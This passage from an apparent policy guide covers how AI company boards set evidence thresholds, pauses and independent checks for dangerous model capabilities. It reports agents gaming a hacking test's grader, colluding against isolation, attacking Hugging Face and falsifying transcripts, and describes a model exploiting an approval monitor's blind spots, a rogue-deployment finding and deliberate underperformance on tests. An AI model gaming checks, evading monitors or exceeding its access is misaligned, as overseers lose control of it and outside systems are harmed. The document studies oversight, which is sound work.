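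Reversible measures require less evidence mainly because a mistake does little harm. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Doctors may treat malaria when it is not very probable, because it kills quickly, but want to be almost certain of lung cancer before starting chemotherapy, because the treatment is so toxic. A two-week pause is more like treating malaria. If the alarm was false, the company loses that time and some of its staff's trust in alarms, which can take much longer to recover.

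The threshold also depends on whose losses the board counts. If the company would bear only a tenth of the $1.5 billion, a board that counted only that share would set the threshold for the pause at $50 million ÷ $150 million, or 33%. Its arithmetic would be correct, but it would carry on after one alarm and even after the two flawed ones. An official who receives a company's decision should therefore ask which losses the board counted.

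### What it is worth to wait for more evidence

Pauker and Kassirer later added a second threshold. As *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* summarises, the doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, investigates between the two, and treats without further tests above the higher one. A company can act similarly, but it can also restrain the model while it investigates.

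We can use the invented numbers to estimate what the investigation is worth. After one alarm, the board's best immediate choice is to pause, which is worth $160 million. Now suppose the board could see the result of an independent second test before choosing. The test has about a 20% chance of raising another alarm, in which case the board would stop the model and gain $1,270 million, and an 80% chance of coming back clean, in which case a pause would barely break even. On average, choosing after the test is worth about $250 million, so the result is worth roughly $90 million to the board.

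A test is only worth this much if its result could change the decision. An alarm on a test with shared flaws would raise the probability to 25%, and the board would keep pausing as planned. In the Model K example, the repeat test would move the estimate from 30% to either 60% or 10%. With these costs, the board should pause at 30%, stop at 60%, and keep the pause at 10%. The test is worth running because it could lead the board to stop, but the board shouldn't expect a good result alone to end the pause.

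Economists have a more general argument for keeping options open. As *Metis AI* (2026) recounts, Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences are uncertain, being able to decide differently later has extra value, which they called quasi-option value. Dixit and Pindyck compared making an irreversible commitment to exercising a financial option, which gives up the chance to wait, and concluded that such commitments need a higher standard of evidence. The argument applies to releasing a model, because the company cannot take back what users have already done with it. It also applies to stopping a project entirely, if the team would scatter and the company could not restart the work.

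*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) applies this reasoning to a regulator and a firm. In its model, people learn about a technology by seeing what happens when the firm scales it up and by waiting for its effects to become clearer. Scaling up is irreversible, and waiting delays the benefits. The firm may know more than the regulator, but it may also undervalue the harm to others or gain more than others do from success.

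In a formal model of a firm and its regulator, an adaptive speed limit provably gives the regulator the best worst-case result. This limit is a cap on the technology's scale that moves as evidence arrives. The firm has strong reasons to go fast, so if it stays below the cap, it is keeping open the option to halt, and that caution benefits everyone else too. The regulator therefore loses nothing by leaving the firm free below the cap. In an AI company, the equivalent would be a board that lets access to an AI model grow in steps, from 10 engineers to 50 to 400, and sets each step according to the latest tests. The result assumes that the regulator can see the scale and enforce the cap, but a real regulator may struggle to do either for an AI model that a company uses only internally.

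Waiting for evidence can also close options. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) helps explain how by distinguishing step hazard from state hazard. Step hazard is the danger of moving to a stronger model with unknown properties. State hazard is the danger of having the current model in use, and it accumulates every month. A pause in training removes the step hazard, but the state hazard continues. If Model K can already break into hospitals, the company should stop the 400 engineers who use it from doing so, because pausing only the training of its successor leaves that danger in place.

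Some options are lost after a certain point. Restricting access to a model achieves much less once outsiders have copied it, and withdrawing it does damage of its own once customers depend on it. A board that wants to wait for a second test should therefore ask how the model will be used in the meantime. If its use will stay the same, the board has decided to accept the risk for as long as the test takes.

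### Unknown base rates and losses nobody can price

Nobody knows the base rate. The 2% is made up, and every later figure depends on it. But a board can instead calculate how high the base rate would have to be to justify each measure. After one alarm with a likelihood ratio of 8, the pause is justified if the base rate is above about 0.4%, and the full stop is better than the pause only above about 7%. Directors whose guesses range from 1% to 5% can therefore agree on a pause without agreeing on the base rate. If their guesses range from 1% to 15%, they agree that some measure is needed but disagree about which, so they know the base rate is worth debating.

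The likelihood ratio is uncertain too. A team can measure how often its test flags models that everybody considers safe, but it has few models that are known to be dangerous, so the 80% figure for dangerous models is partly guesswork. The same remedy works here. With a 2% base rate, the pause is still justified if the ratio is 2 instead of 8.

A harder objection is that some losses have no price. A board may reasonably refuse to put a dollar value on thousands of deaths, but it often doesn't need one to decide. At a probability of 14%, the pause is worth its cost if it would avert a loss of more than about $360 million, and directors who disagree about the dollar value of a catastrophe can usually agree that it is higher than that.

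A minimum of this sort may not be enough to decide on drastic measures. Gan deals with this by reporting catastrophe risk and lost services separately, without converting one into the other, so that a decision-maker can compare them directly. In Gan's scenario, an AI developer first puts all its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development path with a delay. Even if safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to work, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the scenario is more useful for setting out a choice than for forecasting.

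Another approach is to limit the risk itself. The AI Futures Project has suggested capping the existential risk that each company may create, for example at 1% a month, with outside assessors judging the risk. A cap doesn't require setting a price, but it does require measuring the risk, which nobody can yet do reliably. The 1% cap is also less strict than it sounds, since a company could stay within it every month and still create about an 11% risk of catastrophe over a year.

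### Tiny probabilities and the dangers of pausing

If the possible harm is large enough, multiplying it by even a tiny probability seems to justify any measure. Suppose a disaster would cost $1 trillion and a $50 million pause would prevent it. The pause is then worth its cost if the chance of disaster is just one in 20,000. That is far below the base rate, so by this reasoning the company should pause for every model, whether or not a test has raised an alarm. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that a planner who cares about everyone's welfare would give up a substantial share of an economy's consumption to remove a long-run extinction risk that seems almost negligible. Some philosophers accept this kind of conclusion. Hans Jonas argued in 1979 that when consequences are irreversible, people should deliberately give extra weight to the worst ones.

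The calculation is wrong if it counts the whole trillion as a benefit of the pause. A two-week pause averts only the harm that people can prevent with what they learn or fix during it. If nobody has a test to run or a safeguard to install, that is almost nothing, however terrible the disaster. Repeating such pauses forever amounts to a full stop, which can have vast and unlikely harms of its own, such as leaving the technology to a more reckless developer. Anyone arguing from tiny probabilities has to count those harms too.

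The objection is partly right. If a measure's burden is small enough that the base rate of danger alone justifies it, the company should adopt it for every model without waiting for someone to raise a warning. Monitoring during tests may well be such a measure.

Pauses can also make the world less safe. Painter (2025), a policy director at METR, describes the hardest case in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*. A developer may believe that dangerous models are already widely available elsewhere, so stopping would not reduce the risk and might increase it. Early proposals for safety frameworks let a developer in this situation continue, but only if it told the authorities that the overall risk was now intolerable and argued for state intervention. This condition matters because any company in a race can persuade itself that it is the responsible one.

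A board can include this danger in the cost of the measure. If a full stop would raise the chance of a $4 billion accident at a rival by five percentage points, that adds $200 million to its cost. The stop is then worth its cost at probabilities above 30% instead of 25%, and is better than the pause above 46% instead of 38%. The cost of the two-week pause hardly changes. Gan reports an AI Futures Project estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, so two weeks would use up roughly a sixteenth to an eighth of the lead. But two rival companies in the same country may be much closer together, and several pauses a year would use up more of the lead.

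The value of a pause also depends on how the company uses it. Gan distinguishes a pause in which the company gives all its computing power to customers from one in which it moves that power to safety research. The first kind produces no new safety knowledge, while the model already in use continues to create risk. Directors who approve a pause should therefore also approve a plan for the work to be done during it.

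### Agreeing the thresholds in advance

Once people know a result, they can more easily adjust any of these numbers to support the decision they want. An executive who wants to launch can find reasons to halve the likelihood ratio, and a worried researcher can find reasons to double the loss. If the board has already written down that it will pause above 3% and consider a stop above 40%, both have to argue about the evidence instead.

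Agreeing in advance also helps people who disagree about how soon dangerous capabilities will arrive. The Carnegie Endowment's primer calls if-then commitments a compromise, because people who think a dangerous capability is near expect them to bring strong safeguards soon, while people who think it is far off expect them to require little more than tests. Painter makes the same case, and adds that a written commitment makes executives fund security earlier, because they can see that the commitment might one day delay a product.

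It is hard to write a threshold that is measurable and also tracks the right danger. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers were divided over red lines, which are fixed points that trigger a major response. One, a former employee of a leading AI company, called them "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Another said that the more concrete a red line is, the less it tracks the danger that motivated it. A third feared that a line set too early would hold back useful work.

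Companies have mostly kept their capability thresholds vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only one of Anthropic's, for AI that accelerates AI research, was fairly precise in numbers, and that the company did not explain how it would measure this. A board can be more exact than its company's published framework because it can decide how probable a dangerous capability must be to justify each measure, even when nobody can define the capability precisely.

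### The evidence dilemma

Governments face a version of the same problem, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence dilemma. AI abilities improve quickly, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The 2025 edition put the danger of waiting more strongly, saying that a sudden leap in capabilities could "even make mitigation impossible" (quoted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025).

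Deciding whether to act on ambiguous evidence is hardest when the only option is one large step. A government with several measures available can match each to the strength of the evidence, demanding test results on slight evidence and reserving a ban for strong evidence. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) recommends starting with early risk assessment and transparency, which impose little burden and produce the evidence that later decisions need. Some of the difficulty remains because governments find their own measures hard to reverse, and few laws expire within weeks. A measure that is hard to lift needs stronger evidence than the same measure with an end date.

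### The zone of ambiguity and warning levels below the thresholds

When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its scaling policy, it admitted that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. It described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests and the results are no longer strong evidence either way. In Bayes' rule, a test that almost every new model passes has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so a board would learn almost nothing from running ten more like it.

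Slower studies can produce results too late to be of much use for a decision, however well researchers design them. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models had appeared by the time it ended.

Anthropic applied stronger safeguards despite its uncertainty, as with Claude Opus 4, but found that this uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Both results follow from the action threshold, which rises with the burden a measure imposes. Safeguards on Anthropic's own models were a manageable burden, so a modest probability of danger was enough to justify them. Asking a whole industry to take on a large burden requires a much higher probability, which the same evidence did not establish.

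One way to handle ambiguous evidence is to add warning levels below the main thresholds. At present, a company needs evidence about every stage to conclude that a model can help someone build a biological weapon from start to finish, but it can conclude the opposite by naming one stage where evidence is missing. An intermediate level would concern a single bottleneck, such as how much faster novices finish a laboratory task with the model's help, or how often an expert has to correct the model. Each level would trigger a modest measure, and anyone who wanted to skip it would have to explain why.

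Developers already do something similar. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, describes safety buffers, which trigger a response when a model is still some distance from the threshold, measured in computing power or months. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 could help with known chemical and biological weapons but fell short of its threshold for new ones, and it put protections in place for both. It did so at its own discretion, however. If there had been an agreed level of evidence that required protections, outsiders could have checked whether Anthropic was obliged to add them.

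Not every trigger has to be a test score. Painter suggests using incident reports or measures of how people use a model, because tasks that models fail are becoming harder to find. Anthropic (2026) chose an even simpler trigger after finding it "increasingly difficult" to rule out one of its AI research thresholds. It promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Writing a report takes little effort, so it makes sense to require one without waiting for proof of danger.

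Extra levels bring extra false alarms, for the same reason that a lower cut-off does in breast screening. They are worth having only if the measures attached to them are mild enough to be acceptable even if most of the alarms are false. Swets and colleagues suggested setting two or three thresholds at once, each with its own response. An AI company might tighten access at 3%, pause at 10% and consider a full stop at 40%. No list of levels will cover every surprise, so the policy should let the board act below them as well. In April 2026, Anthropic added a sentence to its policy making clear that it remains free to pause development even when the policy doesn't require it.

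## Checking a warning quickly

A board that tightens access to a model whenever the chance of danger passes 3% will mostly be responding to false alarms. It can tolerate them if someone soon finds out which warnings are real.

### Five checks, from the fastest to the slowest

| Check | What a positive result establishes | What it leaves open | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the same test again | The first score was not a fluke or a slip | Whether the test measures the danger | Hours to a day |
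| Look for leaked answers and a faulty grader | How much of the score the model earned | Whether the model could manage unfamiliar tasks | One or two days |
| Run new, unpublished tasks | The model is not reciting answers | Whether the ability works outside a test | Three days to a week |
| Have experts try the model on realistic targets | The model can help with the real thing | If they fail, whether someone else would succeed | One to three weeks |
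| Bring in outsiders | People with no stake in the release agree | Anything the company keeps from them | Days if they already have access, otherwise a month or more |

The times for the in-house checks are estimates for a company with spare staff and computing power. OpenAI's first view of Astra took a few days, which suggests these estimates are realistic. A company should start all five checks on the first day, because experts and outsiders take the longest to arrange.

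Model K, the invented model from earlier sections, broke into 6 of 20 test networks. If it has a 30% chance of breaking into each network, it will break into 3 to 10 of them in about 95% of repeat tests. A score of 3 on a repeat test would therefore be no reason to withdraw the warning. A score of 0 or 1 would suggest that something differed between the two runs, such as the prompt or the model version.

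The model may have seen published solutions to four of the six networks. To find out, the checkers can search its training data for them, or change unimportant details of each network and see whether the score falls. Even if they exclude those four results, the other two break-ins used flaws the testers had not known about, and memorization is a much less likely explanation for those.

A faulty grader can be harder to spot. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes one in ExploitGym, the hacking test that OpenAI was running when its agents broke into Hugging Face. ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs cannot be broken in the way the instructions require. Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the code that counts as proof of success on any task, including the impossible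 ones. They held back only because they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the code.

Testers can use this by including a few tasks they know to be impossible. If the model passes one, either it cheated or the grader is broken. The score is then worthless, but the danger may still be real, since the ExploitGym agents showed considerable hacking skill when they tried to cheat.

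People who did not write the original test should write the new tasks. The checkers should also give the new tasks to the previous model, because a low score may only mean that these tasks are harder. Tests with experts need a similar comparison. If five professional hackers break into a copy of a hospital network with Model K's help, the board should ask how many could have done it without the model.

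Testing a model for a dangerous ability can itself do damage. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym at once, and some had budgets large enough to run for days. Models from Anthropic and Meta also reached other companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The first repeat of a test should therefore use a few copies of the model with small budgets and no route to the internet.

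### Why a failed attempt proves little

Tests show only the minimum a model can do, partly because testers may stop too soon. Suppose each attempt a model makes at a certain kind of break-in has an independent 1% chance of success. A team that tries 20 times has an 82% chance of seeing no break-in, but an attacker who tries 1,000 times is almost certain to get in.

More attempts solve only part of the problem. Barnett and Thiergart point out that nobody has a principled way to tell whether testers have found the most a model can do. A model that can do only some steps of an attack might also learn the missing ones from material it reads while working. If testers suspect that a model is underperforming on purpose, they can train it on examples of the task to reveal the ability. This works only where people can supply the examples, so it would not uncover a kind of attack that no human has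 thought of.

A failed attempt to elicit a dangerous capability is more reassuring when the worry is misuse by people, because testers then only need to be better than the likely attackers at getting results from the model. Testers have an advantage because they can use a version without safety training and train it further for the task. They lose this advantage if someone steals the model, and they may never have had it over a government's hackers. When the worry is that the model will act on its own, being better than human attackers is not enough, because the model may use abilities that no tester has found.

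A company could measure how good its testers are at finding hidden abilities. It would train copies of an older model to conceal something they can do, give them to the testers without mentioning this, and count how often the testers discover the ability. If they succeed nine times in ten, the board has some reason to be reassured when they find nothing in a new model.

### Evaluators with a desk in the building

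An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who usually works in a company's offices and has access to its systems, staff and documents comparable to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies should host such evaluators continuously. Evaluators who are already there can start checking a warning the day it arrives, because they know the systems and nobody has to negotiate a contract.

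METR, the independent evaluator, ran the first pilot in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The visit exposed several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. An outsider without knowledge of the company's infrastructure would probably have missed at least one of them. Anthropic fixed one bug in less than 24 hours. But METR did not report testing what Anthropic's staff do once the monitors raise an alarm.

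The pilot contributed to METR's first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their strongest internal models. METR concluded that AI agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human knowing (METR, *Progress Report*, 2026).

Charnock and colleagues list three things that evaluators need, each of which can expose gaps in the others:

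- Systems, including internal models, test environments and monitoring tools, so that evaluators can try things for themselves.
- Staff, through interviews, meetings and internal messages, because much of what employees know is not written down.
- Documents, such as test results, agents' logs, incident reports and board minutes.

Evaluators should see as much as the company's own risk assessors or senior safety researchers do. If the company refuses a request, it should give a specific reason.

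Companies have reason to be cautious with evaluators, who may overhear trade secrets. Papers that a company shares can also end up in court, as Capital One found when a judge ordered it to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A company can reduce the risk to trade secrets by having evaluators use its laptops, banning them from taking copies away, and requiring them to wait before joining a competitor.

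Other industries accept similar intrusions. The US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to host embedded evaluators.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR's next visit followed an actual attack. On 8 July 2026 OpenAI set its agents to work on ExploitGym. It meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face. By 11 July they were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could fool it.

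OpenAI was slow to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked whether the intruders had touched its data. An internal alert flagged unusual activity on 19 July. OpenAI found the evidence against its agents on 20 July, nine days after their first commands on the servers and four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and told the public on 21 July. A company that hears of an unexplained break-in while it is testing hacking agents should search its own records the same day.

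OpenAI agreed terms on 29 July with outside investigators Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research. They planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total. At first they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. On the last visit they received nearly 1,200, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They revised their account substantially each time, so it would have been noticeably worse if they had stopped after two days. They published the final account on 26 August, five weeks after OpenAI's admission.

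OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about what the agents did and why. OpenAI excluded its safeguards, the extent of the damage, its plans for repairs, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded earlier incidents in training and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigators could not question the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents, though OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. They could ask for data from OpenAI's infrastructure but not fetch it themselves.

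The investigators could not read everything they did receive. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, so they had AI agents read most of them, using about $400,000 worth of computing. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. They were also copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The attacking agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts. These falsifications were small tests and easy to spot, but a subtler forgery might have escaped notice.

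The investigation is good evidence of how the agents behaved and reasoned between 7 and 13 July, but an official would be misusing it by citing it as reassurance about OpenAI's safeguards.

### Where an evaluator takes an alarming finding

An evaluator who finds something serious needs to know whom to tell. Charnock and colleagues compare four arrangements.

| Who must receive the finding | For | Against |
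|---|---|---|
| Nobody in particular | Companies can easily agree to it and use their existing procedures | The finding may never reach a senior person, and the evaluator has no recourse if staff ignore it |
| A named senior employee responsible for safety | One person has to answer for the response, and the finding leaves the team under review | That person may play it down, or lack the power to impose an expensive remedy |
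| The board or another independent body | Someone with authority can act when management does not | It works only if the body is truly independent and everyone knows when to involve it |
| A government body | Officials may have powers to investigate and order repairs after the company's own procedures have failed | Companies face more legal and reputational risk, and may refuse to host evaluators voluntarily |

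The March pilot at Anthropic seems to have had no set procedure. It went well because Anthropic wanted to fix the problems, but METR's public account describes no next step if the company had declined.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators report findings first to the named employee, then to the board if the findings are particularly serious or remain unresolved, and, once the practice is better established, to a government in exceptional cases. They do not define how serious a finding must be, but the list given earlier of internal warnings that should always reach a board could serve here too. For a dangerous capability, the evaluator should probably tell the employee and the board on the same day. At Anthropic that employee would be the Responsible Scaling Officer, who may have approved the model in question.

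### How fast Anthropic's research is accelerating

The longest of these visits led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment is relevant to Anthropic's threshold for AI research, which concerns a doubling in the rate of progress.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR made its estimate. METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

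The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. The lower figure may mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to tests than other companies' models.

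METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

The published version omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public, and said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could say publicly that the redactions mattered. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who saw it might still disagree.

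### Judging evidence that one may not read

Anthropic's directors should not have this problem. The company's reason for the redactions concerns rival developers, so it does not justify management giving the board the public version. A ministry can ask to read the full text in confidence, but whether it can insist depends on its legal powers.

Until it succeeds, the ministry has only some published estimates and METR's judgement of the rest. The published estimates are all above 1, so the ministry can fairly conclude that progress has sped up. They are too spread out to establish that it has doubled, so the ministry would have to trust METR on that. If it does, Anthropic is roughly at its own threshold. That is ample reason to demand the missing evidence, but a weak basis for imposing expensive requirements on the whole industry.

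METR has earned some of that trust by disagreeing with its host, Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. But METR can return only if companies let it in, and it admits that criticising redactions could affect its access. Partway through the autumn visit, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic during this period and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work, according to Bot Mutiny. These pressures would mostly push METR towards a milder finding, so an alarming one is a little easier to believe.

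Redactions can also change the meaning of what remains. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold, which readers could not have learned from the public wording.

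Someone outside the company therefore has to read both versions, as METR did for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The reviewer can say, without giving away secrets, what kinds of evidence they saw, who selected it, what the company refused to show them, and whether the public version alone would have led them to the same conclusion. Charnock and colleagues would let the company remove sensitive details but not findings that merely embarrass it, and the reviewer would keep editorial control.

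People also quickly drop the qualifications when they repeat findings that nobody can inspect. According to the summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier. The summary left out the range and the restriction to well-specified tasks. An official should check METR's own sentence before quoting the figure.

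### How checking goes wrong

Asking for one more test lets people avoid a decision without rejecting the warning. Such requests can be made in good faith, and the extra four days at OpenAI clearly improved the result. But work on the model may continue in the meantime, and a slow study can be out of date by the time it ends, as Anthropic's laboratory trial in biology was. Before each check, the board should therefore write down which results would change its decision.

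Teams also assess their own work. Anthropic's February report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used AI. METR objected to the small sample and the framing of the questions, and said its own research had found that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. The report also relied substantially on unpublished evidence, as METR pointed out, so few outsiders could have caught the problems with the survey.

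The same caution applies to whoever raised the alarm. The person who wrote the Model K warning designed the original test, so she should explain it to the second team and then let them work without her. The head of the product launch should not choose that team. Charnock and colleagues note that if a developer decides when to invite reviewers, it may invite them when it expects good news.

Secrecy can shut out the people best able to judge a warning. The leading specialist may work for a rival or lack a security clearance, and someone who has clearance may know little about biology. Vetting takes time, so a company should vet two or three specialists for each kind of danger in advance and pay them to be available at short notice.

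A company's staff must also feel free to talk. OpenAI has dismissed Korbak, who was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and the next employee in his position will probably answer fewer questions. This is another reason for the written rules on outside contacts recommended earlier.

### A deadline and a default

The timetable for checking a warning should start the day it arrives. By the third working day, when the warning's author is due a reply, the company should have repeated the test and looked for leaked answers and grading errors. It should have results from new tasks by the end of the first week, and from the experts' first serious attempt by the end of the second. Embedded evaluators should also give the board a preliminary view by the end of the second week. A company without embedded evaluators should allow outsiders 30 days to report.

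If a deadline passes without an adequate result, the company should by default treat the model as if it had the ability, and keep or impose the reversible restrictions that this would justify. The board's safety committee could grant one extension of up to ten working days, with its reasons in writing. It should also define an adequate result before the checks begin, so that a hurried test that finds nothing does not count as one.

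There are two reasonable objections to this default. Staff who want to stop the model could drag out the checks, which is another reason to give the work to people who did not raise the warning. The default might also keep a harmless model restricted forever, because tests can never prove that an ability is absent. The restrictions should therefore end once the estimated chance that the model has the ability is too low to justify them. A serious search by a competent team can often bring the estimate that low.

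In the Model K case, the second team's result may not arrive until Tuesday, four days after the planned launch. Under the default, the 400 engineers wait for it, even if the test machines break down and Tuesday passes with no result. This gives the people who most want the launch a good reason to get the machines repaired.

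## What a board can order while the evidence is unresolved

A full check of Model K, the hypothetical hacking model from earlier sections, could take a month, and engineers will keep using the model in the meantime unless someone stops them. The board has many options between changing nothing and abandoning the model.

### Six measures, from light to heavy

| Measure | Main cost | How easily reversed | Who can usually order it |
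|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a written assessment | A few days of specialists' time | Nothing to reverse | A board committee or any senior manager |
| Restrict access to the model | Slower work for the staff who lose it | Within hours | Management, or the board by instructing it |
| Pause some work, such as tests that use the internet | Delay, plus the engineering needed to make the work safe | Days to weeks, if each project must first meet a new standard | Management, or the board by instructing it |
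| Pause training | Idle or reassigned computing power, and time lost to rivals | Days to weeks | The chief executive, or the board by instructing them |
| Withhold release | Lost revenue and disappointed customers | Easily, since the company can release later | The chief executive; at OpenAI also the board's safety committee |
| Tell the government | Little money, but some legal exposure | Not at all | Management or the board; the law sometimes requires it |

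The costs and times are rough estimates, and the order can change. Withholding a model that nobody expects for another year costs almost nothing, but withholding one promised for Friday may cost more than a short pause in training. Telling the government takes one telephone call, but it comes last because the company cannot take the information back or control what officials do with it.

A written assessment does not reduce the danger, so a board that orders one should normally impose some restriction as well. Management at OpenAI and Anthropic can hardly refuse to cooperate, because both are Delaware corporations and Delaware law gives each director a right to inspect company records for purposes related to the role.

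Access is easiest to restrict before staff have it. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes how OpenAI separates research, in which a model runs in sealed environments, from internal deployment, in which staff use it for everyday work. A model in internal deployment can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. Keeping Model K in the research stage for another week is much easier than taking it away from 400 engineers who rely on it.

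In July 2026, OpenAI described how a new model, built for long tasks, had learned the blind spots of an approval system. Each of the model's steps looked acceptable, but together they led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused internal deployment and added monitors that follow the whole sequence of actions. When it replayed situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new monitors caught considerably more, and the company judged everything they missed to be low in severity. One of the misses was an attempt to get into other employees' computers for no good reason, and a director could reasonably ask who rated it low in severity.

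A board that pauses some work needs to list the work that may continue. Otherwise, the pause may stop the tests that would show whether the warning is correct. When OpenAI moved its research into more secure environments in August 2026, it moved safety and alignment work first.

Withholding a release protects the public from people who would misuse the model, but it does little to stop the model from escaping during a test or a thief from copying it. Those risks were closer to what the employees who spoke to Axios feared.

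For Model K, the board's safety committee could adopt an order like this one:

> From noon on Thursday, only the twelve people named below may run Model K, and only on test networks with no route to the internet. The second team's tests continue. The head of security will confirm in writing by 6 p.m. that nobody else has access. The order stays in force until the committee has seen the second team's result and voted. If there is no result by Tuesday evening, the committee will meet on Wednesday. Anyone who believes that staff are breaking the order may write directly to the committee's chair.

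If a board's order includes names, a deadline such as Thursday evening, and a requirement for written confirmation, the directors can find out by then whether anyone has carried it out. An instruction to "tighten access" would leave an executive to decide what that meant.

### Astra from 6 August to 3 September 2026

Astra is the best-documented case of a company taking several of these measures while still unsure what its model could do. OpenAI's staff tested the model over a few days in early August. On the evening of 6 August, the company concluded from the results and expert opinion that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. It announced this on 7 August, and later gave that date for the finding itself. The announcement contained no scores, so outsiders saw only the company's conclusion.

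OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue. It extended monitoring to every use of the model as an agent, including in training, and strengthened protection of the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. It also planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration that it would delay the release.

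On 18 August OpenAI had still not moved a significant number of Astra workloads to the new environments. Ten days later it restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra. It had held the run back while it set higher safety and security standards for it.

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and gave its evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, staff built a new test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Astra took control far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built one attack that took over the computer when the browser opened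 a file, and another that gave an ordinary user account full control.

The experts' work is the strongest part of this evidence because it used real products and previously unknown flaws. The threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, but OpenAI described one browser and one operating system. Even so, it would have been hard to argue after these results that the model was safely below the threshold.

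OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. The company had paused work when it suspected the danger, but it could release the model once it was sure because its framework does not forbid releasing a model rated Critical. The framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, so by September the decision depended on how good the safeguards were.

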